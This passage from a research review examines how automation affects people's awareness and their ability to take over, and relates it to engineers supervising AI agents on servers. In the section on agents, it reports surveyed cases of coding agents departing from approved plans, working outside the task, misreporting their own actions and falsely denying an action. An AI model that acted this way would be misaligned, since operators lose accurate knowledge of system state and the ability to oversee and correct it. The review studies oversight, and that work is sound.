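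After the failures, students did better at Action Support than at Batch Processing. Students who had taken part in implementation regained control sooner and dealt with more boxes during the manual minute. Those who had queued boxes in advance did worst, both at Batch Processing and at Automated Decision Making, the other level with a queue. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on boxes further down the queue and overlooked what was happening at the time, including the failure. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley writes that advance queuing left people most out of the loop.

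Batch Processing is the clearest case of deciding without acting. The students devised the strategy and chose every box themselves, but they were among the slowest to recover. The closest equivalent on a server is an engineer who decides on a plan of six commands and lets the agent carry them out.

Answering a permission prompt for each command is closer to the Rigid System level. That level does not give people the share in carrying out actions that helped recovery, but it was not one of the two worst. Approving commands one at a time may therefore be less harmful than approving a long plan, though the experiment did not compare the two directly.

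### Better comprehension, worse recovery

SAGAT awareness scores for comprehension were higher with more automation, while those for perception and projection did not differ significantly. Students better understood which boxes mattered most and which tasks were complete when the computer selected the options, alone or jointly with them, than under manual control or at any level where the human alone did the selecting.

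| Level | Who selects | Who implements | Recovery after a failure | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Support | Human | Both | Better | Lower |
| Batch Processing | Human | Computer | Among the worst | Lower |
| Rigid System | Human | Computer | Not among the worst | Lower |
| Automated Decision Making | Computer | Computer | Among the worst | Higher |
| Supervisory Control | Computer | Computer | Not among the worst | Higher |

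Under Automated Decision Making, people had some of the best comprehension but some of the worst recovery. This combination would be hard to explain if people recovered well simply because they understood the situation.

Workload accounts for part of it. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who had to devise strategies, select boxes and monitor the display had little time left to take in the boxes. A student who no longer has to select boxes has time to look over the whole screen.

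The two measures also cover different knowledge. The comprehension questions were about the boxes, and students answered them in trials where the automation was working. To recover, a student had to notice that the computer had stopped eliminating boxes. This requires automation awareness, the part of situation awareness that concerns what the automation is doing and will do. A student could know every priority on the display and still take several seconds to realise that nobody was acting on them. Recovery also takes some readiness to act, which a questionnaire does not test.

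The claim that acting preserves awareness is therefore too broad. In this experiment, acting preserved people's ability to take over, but it did not improve their measured awareness and may have reduced their comprehension by keeping them busy. Similarly, an engineer who has to clear forty disks by hand in an hour could lose track of which servers are left. This is much less likely with one clean-up in an afternoon, when the engineer has time to read the output of each command.

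The students' good comprehension under Full Automation is also weak evidence that an engineer who delegates a job and leaves the desk will understand what happened, because the students had no second task and could watch for the whole ten minutes.

### Approving and executing in the same experiment

Manzey and colleagues came much closer to comparing approvers with executors. They trained 56 engineering students on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves could leak, jam or stick open and sensors could break. When an alarm went off, the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. The repair took sixty seconds, and somebody or something had to keep the affected part of the system stable until it was finished.

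The experimenters assigned the students at random to four groups of fourteen. One group worked without help, and the other three had an automated aid:

- **Diagnosis only.** The aid named the fault, and the student planned and carried out the response.
- **Executors.** The aid named the fault and listed the necessary actions, which the student carried out.
- **Approvers.** The aid named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan.

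The aided groups worked manually for the first of five forty-minute blocks, used the aid for the next three, and worked manually again for the last.

Approvers did best while they had the aid. They ordered the correct repair after about 21 seconds on average, against about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups, although all three received the same diagnoses. They also kept oxygen within its target range longer. They were faster partly because they checked less. On the most complicated faults, a full check required the student to intervene in the system and watch the result, and approvers tended to skip that step. Manzey and colleagues suggest that approvers had got used to not acting during repairs and carried that habit into the checks.

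The executors and the diagnosis-only group controlled the oxygen considerably better in the last block than in the first, while the approvers did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this difference weak. The difference was statistically significant when they combined the two groups that had worked by hand and compared them with the approvers.

The approvers still diagnosed faults as well as the others. They did worse only at stabilising the system, which they had not done by hand for two hours. Lack of practice explains this at least as well as lack of awareness does, and the experiment included no direct questions to students about the system's state. The result is therefore better evidence that running commands maintains an engineer's skill than that it keeps the engineer's picture of the server up to date.

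Near the end of the fourth block, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the fourteen executors accepted it, as did five of the approvers and six of the diagnosis-only group. These differences are too small to be meaningful in groups of this size. Thirteen of the fourteen people without an aid identified the same fault correctly. People who carried out the actions by hand were not detectably better at rejecting the bad advice than the other aided groups, even though the experimenters had warned them that the aid could be wrong.

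Eleven of the eighteen students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, so failure to check does not fully explain these errors. They had spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An engineer who pastes in an agent's command could likewise look at the output without taking it in.

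Timing rules may affect how carefully approvers check. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, on essentially the same task, in which the most automated aid acted by itself unless the participant vetoed it within a fixed interval. Those participants spent more time cross-checking the aid's diagnoses than participants who had to carry out the actions themselves, perhaps because agreeing quickly would not make the aid start sooner. But the two conditions differed in time pressure, which makes them hard to compare.

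### Keeping the last step

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested what happens when a person does only the last step of a task. In a flight simulator, twelve pilots averaging 1,183 flying hours followed a flight path, corrected lights and gauges that had left their normal state, and responded to targets on the ground. They always did the first two tasks by hand, but did the targeting manually, with partial automation or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified each target and the pilot performed the final release. Under full automation, the computer did all of the targeting.

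Pilots followed the flight path most accurately when targeting was fully automated, slightly less accurately when partial automation left them the last step, and least accurately when targeting was manual. But they responded to the lights and gauges faster under partial automation (3.28 seconds on average) than under full automation (3.81 seconds).

The last step may have kept pilots more alert to the rest of the aircraft. However, Hancock had told them that after the fully automated trial they would have to report how many targets the computer had handled correctly, and keeping that count may have slowed them down. Their responses under manual control did not differ significantly from those under either kind of automation, and they made so few errors that the experiment could hardly have shown a difference in accuracy.

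The pilot's last step also falls somewhere between approving and executing, because checking and then releasing what the computer has already selected is not very different from pressing "approve". Hancock's experiment is therefore more useful for comparing some human involvement with none than for deciding whether the human should approve actions or execute them.

### The lumberjack effect

The degree of automation (DOA) is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to carrying out the action. A higher degree improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but people do worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this trade-off to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Several of these researchers also carried out the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments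 that is the main evidence for the trade-off.

Few of the original experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and measured how closely those ranks followed the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 would mean that the outcome consistently rose with more automation, and −1 that it consistently fell.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation |
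|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of automation in routine work is clearer than the loss of awareness. Of the eleven experiments with data on awareness, five showed a decline with more automation, four showed no effect, and two, including the ten-level experiment with the moving boxes, showed an improvement. The meta-analysis also counted some errors, such as following a wrong recommendation, as signs of poor awareness. This makes its figure harder to use as evidence of what people knew, because it also reflects what they did.

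Its most striking result comes from six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to recommending or taking actions. Across these, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This suggests that people should choose their own actions if they may have to take over. Operators who approve or run an agent's proposed command would not be doing this, because they have already given up much of that choice.

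The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments appear to have supplied data on performance after a breakdown. One was the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which people who received recommended actions and carried them out still improved with practice. The problem appeared when the aid also carried out the actions. The meta-analysis is reasonable evidence that heavier automation makes takeovers harder, but it doesn't show whether an executor has an advantage over an approver.

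### From simulators to servers

Most participants were students who had only just learned their task. An administrator with ten years' experience is unlikely to forget how to move a directory after two hours of approving commands, so the life-support experiment may overstate how much skill a professional would lose in the same time. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex systems in real work settings.

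The problem also occurs in familiar tasks such as driving. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving systems recognised hazards more slowly than people who were actively driving, and overestimated their own awareness and readiness to respond. However, driving demands much faster reactions than most work on a server.

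The sessions were also too short, at ten minutes with a simulator or two hours with an aid, to show how a mental model changes over months, and they gave people little time to become complacent. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022) reports that, except among the least trusting participants, people did worse after returning to manual work when their trust in the automation had risen above their own average. Workload had no effect. Operators may trust an agent that has cleaned up disks correctly for months more than they would a laboratory aid, and so could have more trouble taking over from it. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a follow-up with thirty participants, the schedule for alternating automated and manual periods had little effect on awareness or performance compared with the level of automation,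 which casts some doubt on occasional manual work as a remedy.

The laboratory results probably overstate the problem on a server, because the laboratory task moves faster. A student who takes ten seconds to understand the display has already lost some boxes, while an engineer usually has a minute to list the disks and read recent log entries, except during the worst outages. That extra time would remove some of the advantage that acting gives in the first few seconds of a takeover.

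The way the automation failed probably has the opposite effect. In the box experiment, the student took over when the automation failed and could still see the boxes on the display. In the last block of the life-support experiment, students worked without the aid from the start. A failed backup may go unnoticed for several nights, and its cause may be a change that no current display shows. The students had to control what was in front of them, whereas the engineer has to work out what happened two weeks ago. Having run the command could help more with that than acting did with the boxes, because the engineer may remember making the change.

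These experiments did not test that possibility. A closer test would have administrators approve or run a series of changes, then diagnose a fault several days later that one of the changes had caused.

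## Studies of automation in control rooms

Control-room operators resemble system administrators more than students in a simulator do. They look after one large installation for years, see most of it only through instruments, and have long had automation do part of their work. Researchers can also test them in simulators that reproduce a whole plant. In one such experiment, licensed nuclear crews performed no worse as automation increased, but human-factors researchers still disagree about how to interpret this result.

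### Knowing what the automation will do

An operator who knows the exact state of a plant can still be surprised by automation that is about to change it. Researchers at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, studied this problem in nuclear control rooms. *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen, 2013) treats automation awareness as a continuous process that mirrors the three levels of situation awareness. The operator perceives the automation's current status, understands what it means for the plant's behaviour, and anticipates the next statuses and their consequences. An operator who does this well should also be able to act on the automation when necessary.

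Suppose an agent has standing instructions to clean up the web server's disk at two every morning if it is more than 80 percent full. At midnight the engineer, worried about tomorrow's release, copies the previous container image back onto the disk, which takes it from 78 to 83 percent. The engineer knows exactly what is on the disk, but to keep the image from being deleted, they also need to know that the nightly job is switched on, that it deletes any image not in use, that 83 percent is enough to trigger it, and how to stop it.

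*User interface solutions for supporting operators' automation awareness*, a Finnish master's thesis, sets a demanding standard for this awareness. Operators must understand the automation, have the skill to interact with it and be willing to cooperate with it, all well enough to keep the plant safe and efficient in all situations. Nobody can test all situations. Willingness is also closer to trust than to knowledge, so an engineer who understood an agent perfectly but refused to use it would not meet the standard.

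The Finnish researchers studied the idea by building a simulator of an emergency diesel generator system, which powers a nuclear plant if its normal electricity supply fails. They designed the screens to make the automation easy to observe, keep the operator's workload low and show clearly how the system was handling failures.

In *Automation awareness user interface study* (2014), twelve workers from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland used the simulator to carry out the generator's periodic tests, some of them with faults. They also gave interviews and filled in a questionnaire that the researchers had written for the purpose. Three features of the display seemed to help:

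- measurements shown as digits
- graphics showing the status of each value and the limits that matter to the automation
- trend displays.

These features correspond fairly closely to perceiving, understanding and anticipating. For the nightly clean-up, they would be the 83 percent figure, a mark at 80 percent where the agent starts deleting, and a line showing how fast the disk is filling.

*Assessment of automation awareness* (2015) reports that the same features improved awareness considerably, and that users' experience, training and education in automation also helped. Because the Finnish work had so few participants and used a new questionnaire, it is more useful for finding design ideas than for measuring how much any display helps. It also compared ways of showing people the automation, so it doesn't show what happens when the automation takes over more of their work.

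### Eight crews and a stuck valve

The evidence for the lumberjack effect comes mainly from laboratory experiments. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether the effect also holds for professionals doing realistic work, using licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator.

The automation was a computerised procedure system, which helped nuclear operators work through their written procedures step by step. Eight three-person crews each worked under four conditions. In one, they carried out the procedure manually, and in the other three the system did progressively more.

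Each session began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about thirty minutes and involved opening and closing sixteen pilot valves. One pilot valve failed, leaving a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The right response was to close a separate block valve.

The fault then recurred twice, first when a disturbance elsewhere in the plant activated the relief system, and later when an automatic reactor shutdown activated it again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid drop in temperature and a loss of coolant.

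Jamieson and Skraaning found that the level of automation made no significant difference to how fast or how well crews handled the stuck valve, or to their workload. Under the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have handled it worse. Scores on the awareness measure rose with automation, but operators also reported poorer cooperation with the system and more out-of-the-loop problems.

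Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give the statistics for what appears to be the same experiment, run in 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

| Measure | With more automation | Share of variation explained | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant difference | – | – |
| Task performance | No significant difference | – | – |
| Workload | No significant difference | – | – |
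| Situation awareness | Better | 30 percent | 0.05 |
| Operators' rating of cooperation with the automation | Worse | 41 percent | 0.01 |
| Operators' rating of out-of-the-loop performance | Worse | 20 percent | Below 0.01 |

The gain in awareness is borderline statistically significant in the slides, though the two researchers later gave its *p* value as 0.01.

### Five objections

Wickens and colleagues, who had helped to establish the lumberjack effect, published five objections. Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and still cautioned designers against relying on the effect in complex work. The argument resumed in 2024, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* with fifteen commentaries.

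Wickens and colleagues point out that a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. A proper test would have made the system disappear or recommend a wrong step. They find it plausible that an aid for managing faults would help people manage a fault, as long as the aid itself works.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* uses three aviation safety events to argue that such definitions of automation failure are too narrow. For example, automation can work as designed and still cause trouble because a faulty sensor feeds it wrong information. In 2024, one of the experiment's harshest critics conceded that the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures.

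The distinction still matters for an engineer. The stuck valve is similar to a disk fault that stops an agent halfway through a clean-up, but it differs from an outage of the agent itself or a problem the agent caused two weeks earlier. The Halden crews also had the procedure system in front of them throughout, so they never had to take over completely.

*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), another contribution to the exchange, gives less weight to the definition. It argues that human-factors specialists should focus on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but produces an unsafe result. An agent that moves backups to a volume with two weeks of space left is an example of the second case.

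To test situational awareness, the researchers asked operators after each session to rate how important eight plant parameters had been, on a scale from 1 to 6. They then scored whether each operator agreed with experts about which parameters mattered. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They think the test partly measures general knowledge of the plant, which is closer to a mental model than to awareness of the plant's current state.

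Critics added in 2024 that people who answer at the end of a session have the benefit of hindsight. The experimenters replied that the valve fault recurred throughout the session, so operators had to keep track of it, and that nobody has sufficiently validated any awareness measure for process control. They had also waited until the end to avoid interrupting the crews.

Those are good reasons for choosing the test, but Wickens and colleagues are right about its limits. An engineer could correctly rate free space on the second volume as "very important" without knowing that the volume was 86 percent full. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that automation kept the crews better informed about the plant's current state.

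The experiment had only eight crews, and the experimenters accepted that it may have had too little statistical power to detect a real loss of performance. They reanalysed the data with two more scenarios from the same series, which by their calculation raised the power to 0.94, and again found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). A large loss is therefore unlikely, but they could still have missed a small one.

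Every scenario also included a stuck relief valve, so critics suspected that the crews soon learned to expect it. According to the experimenters, the solution was far from obvious, because crews differed in whether they found it and when they applied it, and some never solved the scenario. That is reasonable, but such variation could also have hidden a modest effect of automation.

The lumberjack effect is a trade-off in which automation improves performance while it works and worsens it when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning measured performance only during failures. This limits what their experiment can show about the whole trade-off, but it doesn't explain why the predicted loss was missing.

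Wickens and colleagues think the operators' ratings deserved more weight because the ratings addressed the out-of-the-loop problem most directly. The experimenters suggest that the ratings may reflect the operators' unfamiliarity with the system or dislike of automation.

People tend to rate themselves more favorably when a task has gone well, but these crews reported more difficulty with more automation even though they performed about equally under every condition. They may have had to work harder to understand what the procedure system was doing, with the general workload measure missing that effort. They may also simply have disliked the system.

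Critics also cite a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58 percent of which they judged to include an out-of-the-loop or awareness problem. This is good evidence that the problem occurs among professionals, but it can't show how much automation raises the risk, because the list leaves out flights on which crews using the same automation coped.

The two sides also disagree about what evidence would count against the lumberjack effect. Its defenders treat it as a tendency that depends on the task, the display and competing demands, so a few experiments that don't find it prove little. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a general prediction that should hold in realistic work if designers are to rely on it. Both sides agree that experiments need more realistic failures. So far, the evidence suggests that trained crews do not inevitably perform much worse when a machine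 takes over more of a procedure, but nobody has shown that they keep an accurate picture of the plant's current state.

### Other experiments with automated work

Three more studies in the slides also failed to find the expected loss, though each has a weakness that makes it hard to interpret.

An experiment at the French electricity company EDF compared different degrees of procedure automation. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But the participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. One slide describes them as mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, while another describes them as licensed.

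In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when crews were out of the loop. They found seventeen probable cases, but on closer analysis did not find the loss of performance they had expected. The study varied displays, staffing and scenario complexity, but did not compare these crews with crews who had less automation.

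In the third study, from 1998, experts classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to verify those classifications from records of what the equipment and operators did. They tried counting automatic actions, adding up how long each one lasted and subtracting the operators' manual work. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification, which is a problem for the whole approach. Their earlier article, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, questions why design advice should depend on such levels when their predictive value is doubtful.

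It is also hard to assign a single level of automation to an AI agent. An agent that runs forty read-only commands without asking, then requests approval for three deletions, is highly automated if we count commands but much less so if we count risky decisions. The label "the agent proposes and runs after approval" describes a single command well but an afternoon's work only roughly.

### Knowing less while doing better

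Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, did find a loss of awareness, using SAGAT. Twenty students in nuclear engineering and related subjects handled a simulated steam generator tube rupture, an accident that can release radioactive coolant into the environment. After three hours of training and at least three practice runs, each student worked through the accident with three versions of the procedure, in random order:

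- **Paper.** The student turned the pages and looked up each reading on the plant's screens.
- **Electronic.** The same pages appeared on a screen, with links between related procedures and to the controls.
- **Computer-based.** The screen also displayed the readings and equipment needed for the current step.

The students performed considerably better with the computer-based version than with paper, scoring about 22 points higher on the researchers' performance scale. But their share of correct SAGAT answers was 19 percentage points lower for perception and 18 points lower for projection. Comprehension did not differ significantly.

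Qing and colleagues think this happened because the computer-based version gathered everything the student needed in one place. The simulator had four screens, and students who could work mainly from one paid less attention to the other three. With paper, they had to search for each reading and saw more of the plant as they did so. Physical demand was the only one of six workload components to fall significantly, so the computer seems mainly to have spared students the searching that had kept them informed about the plant.

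The student carried out the steps in all three versions, but awareness still fell when the computer took over part of the monitoring. This suggests that running an agent's commands may not be enough to keep an engineer informed. If the agent has already checked that 60 GB of backups will fit on the second volume, the engineer can run the command to move them without seeing how full that volume is.

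Qing and colleagues conclude that lower awareness could severely affect operators' decisions in an accident. Their data don't show this, since the version of the procedure that gave the lowest average awareness also gave the best average performance. Lower awareness might have hurt performance if something had gone wrong on one of the neglected screens, or if the computer had displayed the wrong readings. The participants were also inexperienced and worked alone, and the experimenters froze each run only once.

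A more advanced kind of computer-based procedure lets the operator authorise a series of steps, which the machine then carries out. This is the control-room equivalent of approving an agent's plan. Qing and colleagues describe this arrangement but did not test it. The Halden experiment came closer to it, because its procedure system could move through steps by itself.

### Signallers and an automatic route setter

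Railway signallers decide which route each train takes and keep the trains apart. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers from a large signal box in London, each with at least five years' experience there, on a simulator of an area they controlled every day. The signallers worked at three levels of automation already in use on British railways. At the first, they set every route by hand. At the second, they told the system to send all trains arriving at a given point along the same path. At the third, they left the work to Automatic Route Setting, which uses the timetable to choose routes and settle conflicts between trains.

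Each session lasted thirty minutes. Halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signaller had to send trains around it.

| | Manual | Fixed automatic routes | Automatic Route Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance against the timetable | 75 percent | 82 percent | 85 percent |
| Workload before the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
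| Time sitting back and watching, per fifteen minutes | 22 seconds | 236 seconds | 365 seconds |

The most automated system gave the best and most consistent results. Workload stayed lowest with this system, even after the closure, but it also rose most steeply. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the signallers were becoming more involved in the task and had to process more information to keep up with the situation. Someone who had been routing trains by hand would already have known much of that information.

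Part of the extra work came from controlling the automation. Signallers can place an electronic reminder on a signal to stop any person or system from setting a route through it. They spent several times as long on reminders with Automatic Route Setting as under the other two conditions, because they had to make sure the system would not send a train to the closed platform. This required them to use their automation awareness to anticipate what the system would otherwise do. In earlier research by the same group, signallers found that the system's complexity made it harder to understand and work with.

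Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness because they lacked a validated test for signalling. Their performance score covered the whole session, so it can't show how well signallers handled the closure itself. The experiment is good evidence that experienced people can supervise automation through a disturbance at lower workload. But Automatic Route Setting kept working throughout, so the experiment didn't test what happens when signallers have to manage without it.

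### From the control room to the server

The engineer's working conditions differ from a control-room operator's in ways that push in both directions.

| | Control room | Servers with agents | Risk from lost awareness on servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the automation can do | A fixed set of functions | Any command its permissions allow | Higher |
| Displays | Permanent and shared by the crew | Separate tools, opened when needed | Higher |
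| Staffing | People on duty at their screens | Often one engineer with other work | Higher |
| Training | Licensing and simulator sessions | Depends on the employer | Higher |
| Finding out the current state | Limited by the installed sensors | Usually possible with a command | Lower |
| Undoing a mistake | Sometimes physically impossible | Often possible from a copy | Lower |

Automation is easier to anticipate when its functions are fixed. A signaller who has watched Automatic Route Setting for five years has seen it respond to the same timetable and junctions many times. An AI agent writes new commands for each job, and may free disk space by deleting logs one night and moving backups the next. Experience with the agent is therefore a less reliable guide to what it will do, even if the results have always been good.

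A permanent display is also harder to design for open-ended work. The Finnish researchers knew which measurements and limits mattered for a diesel generator, so they could put them on the screen in advance. Nobody designing a display for the database server would have included the location of the backups, because it had never changed before the agent moved them.

Control-room staff are also present while the automation works, and even the signallers who sat back were looking at the railway. An engineer who turns to other work while an AI agent changes a system may miss the change and have no colleague nearby who noticed it.

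Control-room staff and system administrators also differ in their training. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards call for control-room staff to train, initially and throughout their careers, on a simulator that represents their control room and covers normal operation and a range of accidents (IAEA, 2006). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects such simulators before accepting them for licensing examinations, according to its *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*. System administrators need no comparable licence. Barrett and colleagues saw some of them rehearse on test servers, but mostly to prepare for a particular change rather than for losing their automation.

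Other differences favour the engineer. A plant operator may be unable to tell whether a valve has closed if its sensor is faulty. An engineer can usually check directly which files a server holds and which services are running, provided they know what to check. The engineer can also often restore a deleted file or an old setting from a copy, whereas coolant that has escaped through a relief valve is gone. These advantages don't prevent a loss of awareness, but they make it easier to recover from, especially when there is time to investigate.

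Performance did not fall at Halden, but that result is a poor guide to most work with agents because the crews had trained for their plant, were watching it, and had a written procedure that set out what the automation was supposed to do next. Conditions are somewhat similar when an agent follows a fixed runbook, a team's written list of steps for a known job, and an experienced engineer stays to watch. If the agent is told only to free some space, the engineer has no list to read ahead in and can't know the next step that way.

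## Developers and on-call engineers who work with agents

Most research on how people keep track of an agent's work is about software developers, because they adopted AI agents early. In these studies, developers watch little of what agents do and rely instead on plans, tests and summaries. There is less evidence about using agents to run systems, and most of it comes from experienced engineers' arguments and accounts of incidents.

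A developer's knowledge of code, knowledge of a system's state, and skill can change independently, so a low score on a test of code knowledge is not evidence that the developer no longer knows a server's state.

### Plans, tests and quick looks

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They chose heavy users. Twelve used agents every day, and thirteen had been programming for at least seven years. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

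The developers oversaw agents in four ways. They set limits beforehand, for example by listing things an agent must never delete. They also planned the work with the agent, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed the results afterwards. Most never went out of their way to read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked mostly skimmed. The developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

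Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers split their work into small tasks, which agents finished too quickly for watching to seem worthwhile. Developers who delegate longer jobs might watch more, though they would also have more reason to do something else while they wait.

When reviewing, several developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. One looked only at the plan and the end result, and did not care what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading, but it assumes that the agent followed the plan. Even if it did, the plan leaves out what happened when the commands ran. For example, a plan to move 60 GB of backups to the second volume could not have included the later reading of 86 percent unless somebody had calculated it beforehand.

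The developers also used other shortcuts. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent more when they knew little about the subject. One gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers to the same prompt. But a test checks only what it covers. The clean-up of the database server, for example, would have passed a test that checked whether the main disk was below 60 percent.

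One developer described having only a "surface level" understanding of code that an agent had written, and took quite a while to work out how to change something as small as a font size. Another read and approved every line, partly because colleagues made decisions in meetings that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Developers can therefore avoid losing track, but doing so takes up some of the time that the agent saves. The researchers interviewed the developers but did not test their knowledge, so it is unclear how much more the second developer knew.

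*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), which combines a survey with fourteen observed sessions, found that developers who read code carefully reported fewer cases of accepting code that later turned out to be buggy. This is a correlation, and careful readers may differ from other developers in many ways.

*The Work Behind Delegation* relies less on developers' self-reports. Researchers watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about forty minutes each, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised the work. They also analysed 102 Reddit threads from the summer of 2026. The researchers found that throughout the process, developers had to maintain their understanding of the agent's work, keep the agent to what they intended, and maintain code quality. In the separate Hedwig survey, 12 of 21 users worried about losing that understanding.

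One stage of the framework matters particularly for mental models. Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots ends with "Learn", in which supervisors update their own understanding from what has just happened. For coding agents, this became "Update Assets", in which developers write down what they have learned in instruction files that the agent reads before the next task. This should make the agent better at the job, and writing a lesson down presumably teaches the developer something too. But some developers have the agent write the file, and then they may never learn the lesson themselves.

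Some developers deliberately do part of the work themselves. One periodically rewrote a risky function or a migration (a change to how a database is organised) without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head." Others said that working out the design before the agent started gave them a clear understanding of it. Such planning could preserve a good mental model of the system, but it would not show them what state the agent had left the system in.

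### When the plan or the report is wrong

Trusting a plan is reasonable if agents rarely depart from it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected complaints from people whose agents had done so. The study started with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find accounts of agents handling a task in ways the user had not expected. The model found 6,623 such accounts in 4,367 posts.

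In 11.5 percent of the cases, the agent had departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 10.3 percent, it had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of fifteen files unchanged after reporting otherwise. A further 7.5 percent involved work outside the task, and 3.2 percent involved false statements about the local environment, such as what existed there or its condition. These false statements most directly threaten an operator's knowledge of the system's state.

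These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure the proportion of delegated tasks that go wrong. People are more likely to post about unusual or infuriating failures, and they can't post about failures they never noticed. The model was also set to avoid false alarms, and it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a validation sample.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the 23 types of failure. Types rated as more serious also tended to be rated as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Misreported actions were among the types rated as both serious and hard to notice. The ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody measured how often people caught these failures. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than users who only thought it plausible, but this comparison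 is a little circular, since someone who had missed a failure would probably say they had never experienced it.

After an agent changed more than it was asked to, one respondent made a habit of checking the actual changes rather than trusting the agent's summary. This is practical for code because version control can list every line that changed. A server has no single list that covers moved backups, restarted services and altered permissions, so an engineer may have to piece the changes together from several logs or rely on the agent's report. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action. An operator with no other source of information would have had little reason to doubt such a denial.

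### What developers learn when AI does the work

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) used a randomised trial to separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it, which interviews and surveys can't do. In the trial, 52 developers worked on two tasks in Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that could produce complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

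The group with AI scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the researchers report as a 17 percent difference (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010). They were not significantly faster, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. The score gap was largest on questions about debugging. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails.

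The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39 percent |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35 percent |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24 percent |
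| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65 percent |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68 percent |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86 percent |

The groups in the first and last rows both had the assistant write the code. Those in the last row then asked about the code, which took a few minutes more, and they scored more than twice as high on the quiz. But there were only two of them, and they chose to ask. People curious enough to ask follow-up questions might have done well anyway.

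The participants used a chatbot, so they still had to put their questions into words and bring the answers into their own code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss because agents require even less of this work, but they did not test an agent.

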